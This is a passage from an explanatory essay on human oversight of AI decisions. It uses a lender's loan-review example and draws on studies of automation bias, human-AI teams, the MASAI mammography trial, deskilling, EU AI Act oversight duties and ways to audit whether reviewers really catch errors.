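The network would get 340 of the 2,000 referred cases wrong and 1,660 right. A reviewer can therefore help in 340 cases and do harm in 1,660. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions, while a rushed one catches 30% and wrongly overturns 10%:

| | No review | Careful reviewer | Rushed reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
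| Network's errors that remain | 340 | 136 | 238 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 0 | 83 | 166 |
| Errors in the 2,000 referred cases | 340 | 219 | 404 |
| Errors in the 8,000 automatic decisions | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 500 | 379 | 564 |

The careful reviewer costs the lender 20,000 euros a month and prevents 121 mistakes, which saves applicants 36,300 euros. The rushed reviewer adds 64 mistakes, which cost applicants 19,200 euros a month. Even if she works twice as fast as the careful reviewer, she costs the lender 10,000 euros a month.

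If e is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, c the share of errors a reviewer catches, and w the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns, review reduces mistakes only when

c × e > w × (1 − e)

When the model's error rate, e, is 17%, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer catches errors at more than about 4.9 times the rate at which she spoils correct decisions. The careful reviewer, with a ratio of 12, therefore reduces the total, while the rushed reviewer, with a ratio of 3, increases it.

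This is also why the lender shouldn't have its officers review everything. Only 2% of the 8,000 automatic decisions are wrong, so to break even, a reviewer's rate of catching errors would have to be 49 times her rate of overturning correct decisions. At the same rates as before, the careful reviewer would catch 96 errors and create 392, bringing the total for all 10,000 applications to 675 errors. She might well overturn fewer decisions when the cases are clearer, but to break even she would need to wrongly overturn less than about 1.2% of the correct ones. Abstention makes review worthwhile because the cases it sends her are ones in which errors are common.

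### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who assigned mammograms to categories of suspicion. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

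| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the images that came with wrong suggestions. Almost a third of the suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong, so the radiologists had more reason to become suspicious than they would with a good system.

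People are also more likely to overlook things that they rarely find. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A loan officer may therefore catch a smaller share of errors when one file in 50 contains an error than when one in six does. This is another argument for reviewing only the doubtful cases.

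### Whether explanations help reviewers

One possible remedy is to show reviewers how the model works. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple linear model. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat.

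People who saw the weights of a model that used only two facts about each flat were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual flat, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers suspected information overload. More faithful explanations would not remove this problem, because the weights were the model itself.

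The participants were not property experts, and an experienced loan officer might make better use of a points score. But the lender shouldn't assume that a readable model makes people good reviewers. The lender's software could instead point out what is unusual about an application, which directs the officer's attention to the cases where the model is most likely to fail.

### What happens when people and AI work together

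*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It reports performance differences as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the results are).

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54), and adding the AI raised performance when the person was better alone (g = 0.46). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the lender's officers do.

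One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time in each:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, people could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

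Results vary widely between experiments around these averages, and the lender's arrangement differs from most of them because its officers see only the cases that are hard for the network. The lender needs to know whether the officers or the network do better on those 2,000 cases. It can find out by giving officers a few hundred referred files without the network's score and comparing their decisions with the network's. If the officers get fewer than 17% wrong, their judgment can improve the lender's decisions.

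In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers and almost none of the earlier experiments. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of 1,955 measurements, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

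Explanations made no significant difference in the first analysis, but in the second, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation. That could be only because explanations persuade people to follow an AI that performs better than they do, in which case explanations would also persuade them to follow its mistakes. The second analysis also linked better results to dividing a task between the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

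### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial in southern Sweden tested an opaque model, a fixed division of labour and the radiologists together. The model, Transpara, is a commercial deep-learning system that rates each mammogram's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. It marks suspicious areas for radiologists but doesn't show why it marked them.

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022 the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that procedure or to one with AI, which worked as follows:

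1. Transpara scores the mammogram. If it fails to produce a score, two radiologists read the image as usual.
2. One radiologist with more than two years' experience reads mammograms that score 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that score 10.
3. The radiologists can see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marks suspicious areas, but they first read the image without the marks.
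4. The system flags the riskiest 1% of mammograms. Radiologists have instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
5. A radiologist makes every final decision, and can send a difficult case to a meeting of two.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, checked the safety of the new procedure after the first 80,000 women. Their figures show how well the score sorted the cases in the AI group:

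| Score | Women | Cancers found | Mammograms read per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The trial deliberately used bias. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a group contained few cancers, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it contained many. Radiologists did not recall every woman the system flagged. Of the 490 mammograms it rated riskiest, they recalled 189 women, 136 of whom had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically could have caused up to 301 more false alarms, on top of the 617 in the AI group.

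The full results are in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years.

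| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the trial, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether AI would increase interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Its designers had decided beforehand to accept a rise of up to 20%, and the results rule out a rise above 18%. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

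Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the numbers of interval cancers in the two groups, about 82 and 93, differed by only 11. Most of the 76 would therefore probably not have been discovered within two years. Finding them early may save lives or lead to some women being treated for cancers that would never have harmed them. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones and that the least dangerous kind of early growth did not increase, which makes it more plausible that early detection saves lives.

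No group in the trial relied on the AI alone, so the results don't show how much the radiologists added to it. The trial also used only one AI system and one make of scanner, and most of its radiologists were experienced. Still, it measured what happened to women when radiologists used the model, which didn't require explaining any of the model's scores.

### Loss of skill

Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists might come to rely too much on a system that has proved safe. Colonoscopy offers some evidence that reliance can weaken skill, although *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, names it alongside breast screening as the area with the strongest evidence that AI helps. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared how doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after they began using it. The doctors found at least one precancerous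 growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

The study compared two periods and did not assign patients at random, so the patients or the workload may also have changed between the periods. If the drop reflects lost skill, it matters most when the AI fails and the doctors have to take over. The lender has the same problem if its officers must one day decide all 10,000 applications by hand. It could have them decide some files each month without seeing the network's score, which would keep them in practice and let the lender measure how well they do without it.

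New staff who rely on a model may never acquire the skill to review its output. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than classmates without one, but did 17% worse in a later exam where no one had a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

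### What the AI Act requires of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
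- stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties take effect with the other high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for credit assessment. Neither article requires a reviewer to be able to explain the model or to catch a minimum share of errors, so the rushed reviewer could work in a system that has every feature on the list.

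### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. Green argues that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them. They follow bad advice from algorithms, reject good advice, and are poor at telling the two apart. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty systems. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate model by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the people who bought the model.

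Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would review and approve that justification before the agency could go ahead.

Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are unreliable and may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He concludes that institutions should be built on distrust of overseers, with other people checking their work, much as democracies check officials. This answers the claim that oversight can't work, but only for organisations willing to pay for the checks.

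Wood and Rebera are more hopeful about individuals. They agree that putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee control, but argue that people with good character and trained judgment can responsibly use systems they don't fully understand. They write mainly about the military, and in one of their examples an opaque system flags a man as a threat, but an operator watching the video sees that he is unarmed. The operator catches the error because he has time and can check the fact directly. A loan officer can check a payslip in the same way, but she can't directly check whether an applicant will repay. Wood and Rebera also treat judgment as a finite resource, which is a reason not to use it up on 8,000 routine files.

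MASAI shows that people can work usefully with an opaque model. It also tested the whole arrangement before anyone relied on it, as Green asks. His objection therefore applies to an organisation that adds a reviewer but never measures what she achieves.

### Checking that review is real

The lender should first check the *override rate*, the share of referred decisions that officers overturn. The network gets 17% of these decisions wrong, so officers who overturn only 1% can catch at most 20 of the 340 errors. But a higher rate is weak evidence of careful review. The careful reviewer overturns 287 decisions (14%) and the rushed one overturns 268 (13%), yet 71% of the careful reviewer's overrides are right, compared with 38% of the rushed reviewer's. Someone has to recheck a sample of overturned decisions to see this difference.

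The lender can directly measure how many mistakes officers catch by planting errors, as airports do when they project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. It could mix 50 invented applications into each month's referrals, each with a wrong decision like ones the network has made before, such as a refusal based on misread weekly pay. Careful officers would catch about 30 and rushed officers about 15, with only a 1% or 2% chance of confusing the two. The lender also needs to plant applications that the network decided correctly, or officers could pass by overturning everything. It takes about 150 of these to tell a 5% rate of wrongful overturns from a 10% rate. Officers should know that the lender plants files, but not which ones.

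Time per case is the easiest check, because the software already records when an officer opens and closes a file. If the job takes 15 minutes and half the files close within one, officers are not phoning employers about those files. The lender should also log whether the officer opened the payslip, since a file can stay on the screen while she does something else. Short times often reflect the workload, so the lender should look at the quota before it blames the officer. In an eight-hour day, an officer with 40 files to clear has 12 minutes for each, and one with 160 has three.
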